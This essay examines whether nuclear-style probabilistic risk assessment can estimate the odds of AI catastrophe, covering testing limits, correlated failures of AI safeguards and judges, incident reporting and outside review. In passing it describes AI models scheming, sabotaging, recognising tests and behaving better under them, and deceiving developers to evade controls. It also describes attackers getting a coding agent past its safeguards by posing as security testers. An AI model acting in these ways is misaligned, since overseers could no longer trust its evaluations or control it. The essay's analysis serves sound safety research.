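Regulators have begun to require risk assessments anyway. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to modelling the systemic risks of their most advanced systems and estimating the probability and severity of harm. They must use methods that are at least "state of the art", a term the code does not define, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Instead of giving a number, a company may describe a risk as "moderate" or place it in a table of likelihood and impact.

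California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the results. It defines these as risks that an AI model will contribute materially to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't require developers to estimate the probability of such an incident.

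As of late 2026, no developer appears to have published a calculated probability of an AI catastrophe. In October 2025 Anthropic released an assessment of whether one of its models might sabotage human efforts in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe, and described the risk as very low but not completely negligible. A month earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%, but this was his personal opinion about AI in general, not a company estimate for any system.

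## Which conditions for a usable estimate hold for AI

Engineers who estimated the chance of a core melt or a Shuttle loss depended on six things. They had failure records for most of the parts, could judge which failures were independent, and were studying a machine that stayed much the same. They could also list most of the ways it might fail, learn from accidents that stopped short, and have outsiders check the work. Even reactors never met all six conditions fully. AI catastrophe pathways, the sequences of events by which an AI system could cause or enable harm on a very large scale, meet most of them less well:

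| Condition | Reactors | AI systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the parts | Long records for pumps, valves and power supplies | Test results for some steps, almost nothing for others |
| Independent failures | Separate equipment, with some shared causes | Different models often make the same mistakes |
| A stable system | Plants run for decades | Developers replace models within months |
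| A bounded list of paths | Nearly all the danger came from melted fuel | No single source of harm |
| Precursors | Plants must report faults, and the regulator analyses them | Scattered records, with few near misses |
| Independent review | Poor in 1975, better later | Improving quickly, but with few calculations to review |

### What testing can measure

A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, but researchers can test some steps of a pathway to catastrophe directly. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that covered sabotage, strategic deception and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own. Nobody has data on how often a highly capable AI would try to escape human control if it had a real chance, or how often people would stop it in time.

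Even a long test without a failure proves little. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much confidence an engineer should gain from software that runs without failing. They start from a prior that favours no failure rate over any other. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting a further *t* hours is

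*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. If an engineer can test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million hours without a failure, they must more or less believe before the test begins that the system will run that long.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test a flight computer that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

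AI companies can run far more copies than that. With a million, the wait falls to about 14 months, but a million copies in use also have a million times as many chances to fail. If they have all run for six months without a catastrophe, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 50% chance of getting through the next six months without one, however many copies there are. That figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because the formula assumes no prior opinion about the failure rate, and almost everyone has one. But anyone who gives much better odds is relying mostly on something other than the clean record.

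Testing works better for situations that come up rarely and take little time to simulate. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that receives one input a month could be tested to the same standard in about 16 days at ten inputs a second. An AI developer could likewise give a model thousands of simulated chances to sabotage a project. The results carry over only if the tests resemble real use, which is harder to arrange for an AI than for a flight computer. Some models can recognise a test and may behave better when they do.

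Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose engineers made a repair after every failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that show up most often get fixed first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can rule that out. Developers who retrain a model to stop one kind of bad behaviour face much the same problem.

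A developer's record with earlier products is weak evidence too. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the engineer had no prior view of how likely it was to succeed, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five safe models in a row would give 6/7, or 86%. Littlewood and Strigini think this formula is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones.

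Regulated industries face the same limit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Three safeguards that fail together

Someone also has to decide whether each answer in a test was acceptable. Doing this by hand is slow, so developers often use other AI models as judges. They also use models to filter requests and monitor agents. An analyst who multiplies the failure probabilities of several such safeguards assumes that they fail independently.

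Language models make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while guessing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

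Later studies also found that AI models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

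Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more similar judges can't raise the result above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Part of the agreement may reflect debatable items, since Kohli included many on which people disagree and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. But most of the panel's shortfall remained after Kohli adjusted for each item's difficulty.

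Stronger models may be less independent of one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These three were right 91 to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

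Suppose that a dangerous request gets through only if three AI safeguards all miss it, and that each misses it with probability 0.1. If a shared cause accounts for 10% of each safeguard's failures, the chance that all three fail is

0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107,

compared with 0.001 if they fail independently. A shared cause would have to account for about 23% of each safeguard's failures to produce a correlation of 0.21, and about 59% to produce 0.56:

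| How the three safeguards fail | Chance that all three fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| Shared cause behind 10% of failures | 1 in 93 | 11 times |
| Correlation of 0.21 | 1 in 43 | 23 times |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 1 in 17 | 59 times |
| Always together | 1 in 10 | 100 times |

These correlations come from judging ordinary answers, so they are only a rough guide to safeguards under attack. Attackers look for requests that get past every safeguard at once, which probably makes failures more correlated. But safeguards that work differently should share fewer failures. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, so a weaker but different monitor may add more protection than a second strong one. Requiring a person to approve certain actions could add even more, if that person does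 not simply trust the AI.

Experiments can disprove independence but can't establish it for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli describe a study by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicted. Those failures were common enough to observe. Suppose instead that two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If a shared flaw makes them fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing still has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

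### A system that changes within months

An estimate also has to describe the system in use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned readers not to multiply the Reactor Safety Study's core melt probability by 1,000 to predict accidents in 2000, when the country might have 1,000 reactors. The Commission said this calculation would not be valid because plants built over the next 25 years would differ from those in the study. It expected the newer plants to be safer, as cars and aircraft had become.

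AI models change much faster. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's argument about one kind of risk from Claude Opus 4.6. By September, Hossain and colleagues were using Claude Opus 5. Each new model is also meant to be more capable, which can make a dangerous step easier. An estimate for the old model may therefore not even be a safe upper limit for the new one.

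Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system might find and exploit failure modes that nobody had listed. They compare the analyst's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

An analyst can at least state the period an estimate covers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Because the assessment is tied to a period rather than a product release, it also covers models that a company uses but has not released. It has to be repeated before it goes out of date, and nobody knows exactly when that is.

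Some evidence carries over from one model to the next. Engineers often build trust in a machine by making small changes to a proven design, as the builders of the Delta rocket did. Littlewood and Strigini think this works less well for software because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Nobody has one for AI models either, so a developer would have to test a modest update to find out whether it behaves almost exactly like its predecessor.

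### No single source of harm

Rasmussen's team could argue that its list of accidents was nearly complete because only melted fuel could release a very large amount of radioactivity. Jackson and colleagues think AI has no such limit, since general-purpose systems work in open-ended settings and their failures can't be clearly bounded. They point to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of many varied and overlapping risks.

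A shorter list might be possible if analysts started from the catastrophe and worked backwards, as Rasmussen's team did. An AI system could kill a very large number of people only by some physical means, such as a pathogen, nuclear weapons, or the collapse of food, water or power supplies. Analysts can study the defences around each of these without predicting every way an attack might begin. This approach is reasonable for sudden catastrophes, but it would be much less useful for a gradual loss of human control, which might have no single step that everyone could watch.

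Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a more basic objection to lists of failures in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that accidents in complex systems often come from interactions between parts that are all working as designed. Investigators concluded that NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. In their account, the jolt of the legs unfolding produced a signal that the software interpreted as touchdown, so it shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors behaved as expected and the software followed its requirements, so a fault tree that listed only broken parts would have left this accident out of its estimate.

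The objection applies strongly to AI. A model that helps a criminal write malicious software may be working well, and two harmless agents may cause damage when they respond to each other. Leveson proposes that engineers examine how a system is controlled and ask when each command would be unsafe. This could find dangers that a fault tree misses, but it doesn't estimate their probability. PRA need not be limited to broken parts, however. Wisakanto and colleagues include harms from an AI's competence as well as its mistakes, and an analyst who has found a dangerous interaction can add it to a fault tree as an event. It is harder to find data on how often these interactions occur.

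### Near misses and who records them

Precursors helped make up for the small number of core melts, and some AI incidents could serve the same purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to target about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by pretending to be security testers, and a few of the intrusions succeeded, so several steps of a much worse attack had already happened.

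To treat this as a precursor, an analyst would need the probability that such a campaign would have led to a catastrophe. If that probability were 1 in 10,000, the campaign would be an "important" event on the nuclear regulator's scale. If it were 1 in 10 million, the campaign would not count as a precursor. The regulator calculates this probability with a model of each plant. No accepted model exists for AI, and nobody publishes the equivalent of reactor-years, such as the number of hours AI agents have spent with access to sensitive systems.

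The records are also incomplete. The AI Incident Database and a similar OECD monitor rely mainly on news reports, so they contain few events that companies noticed and stopped privately. Anthropic disclosed the espionage case voluntarily.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but most categories of incident require actual harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) counts only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Most accident precursors recorded at nuclear plants hurt no one, so the regulator would not have heard about them if plants had to report only events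 that caused injury.

### Who can check the work

Lewis and colleagues wrote that peer review was the only way the technical community knew to assure the quality of something as complex as the Reactor Safety Study. Of the conditions for a usable estimate, peer review has improved the most for AI. OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, and reviewers have recently begun to see AI companies' own safety arguments.

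METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from models automating its research was very low. The reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions. The Lewis Committee carried out a similar exercise, though it had a year and a far longer document to review.

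In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees, as described in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

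These arrangements give outsiders a much better chance of finding a bad assumption. They still depend on the companies' consent, and METR now works inside both companies, so it could miss the same problem in both reviews. Reviewers also have few calculations to check. Because Rasmussen's team had published the steps in its calculation, the Lewis Committee could show that an estimate for three control rods rested on an arbitrary average. A reviewer who reads that a risk is "very low" can challenge the reasoning but has no calculation to check for errors.

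### Should policy depend on the number?

The case for calculating a probability anyway is that a decision implies one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion a year and halve the chance of human extinction from AI. A government values avoiding extinction at $2,000 trillion, or about $250,000 for each person alive. The rule is worth its cost if the yearly chance of extinction is above

$100 billion / (0.5 × $2,000 trillion) = 1 in 10,000.

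A government that rejects the rule because of its cost is acting as if the chance is lower. Wisakanto and colleagues would have the government write down that assumption, with the evidence and a wide range, so that others can challenge it. That seems better than leaving the assumption unstated.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to calculate the probability that people lose control of a highly advanced AI. He calls it the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. In 1959 Compton told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if its chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to measure one part of the problem by having weaker AI models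 supervise stronger ones in four games and studying how the supervisor's success changed with the gap in ability. With a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, they estimated that supervision would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three.

Games between today's models are an attempt to replace opinion with data, and the results are not reassuring. But estimating the probability of losing control in the real world requires extrapolating from these games to systems that don't exist. Butler and Finelli warned about the same step in software, where a model that fits common failures may be wrong about rare ones. Tegmark has put the probability of losing control, which he calls the Compton constant, at about 90%, but the games alone can't establish that figure.

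Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that estimating a probability requires either similar past cases or a well-tested theory, and that extinction from AI has neither. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check their skill at predicting an event that happens at most once. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

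The safety rule above illustrates their point. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly, and the AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600. Only one of these figures supports the rule, so people would still have to agree on whose forecast to use.

Their advice is harder to follow when no policy is good under every estimate. Better defences against cyberattacks are worth having whatever the estimate, but delaying a powerful model for a year is expensive if the risk is negligible and perhaps essential if it is high. Officials who refuse to use a probability still have to decide whether to delay the model. The objection is also much stronger against forecasts of extinction than against an estimate of a step that has been measured, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request.

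A more modest approach is to use trees only for rankings and bounds, roughly as the regulator told its staff to do in 1979. As with reactor accidents, ranking works best when the estimates being compared share most of their assumptions. It is therefore better suited to comparing two filters on the same AI model than to comparing a cyberattack with a gradual loss of control, where the estimates share very few assumptions.

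Bounds don't require the steps in a chain to be independent. However the steps are linked, the chance that all of them happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. The three safeguards can't all fail more than 1 time in 10, even if they always fail together. Suppose that 300 realistic attempts by novices with an AI's help all fail at a laboratory step that a biological attack requires. By the rule of three, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 1%, and so is the chance that an attempt leads to a full attack. If a hundred people tried, one could still succeed, and the trial would have to be repeated for the next model.
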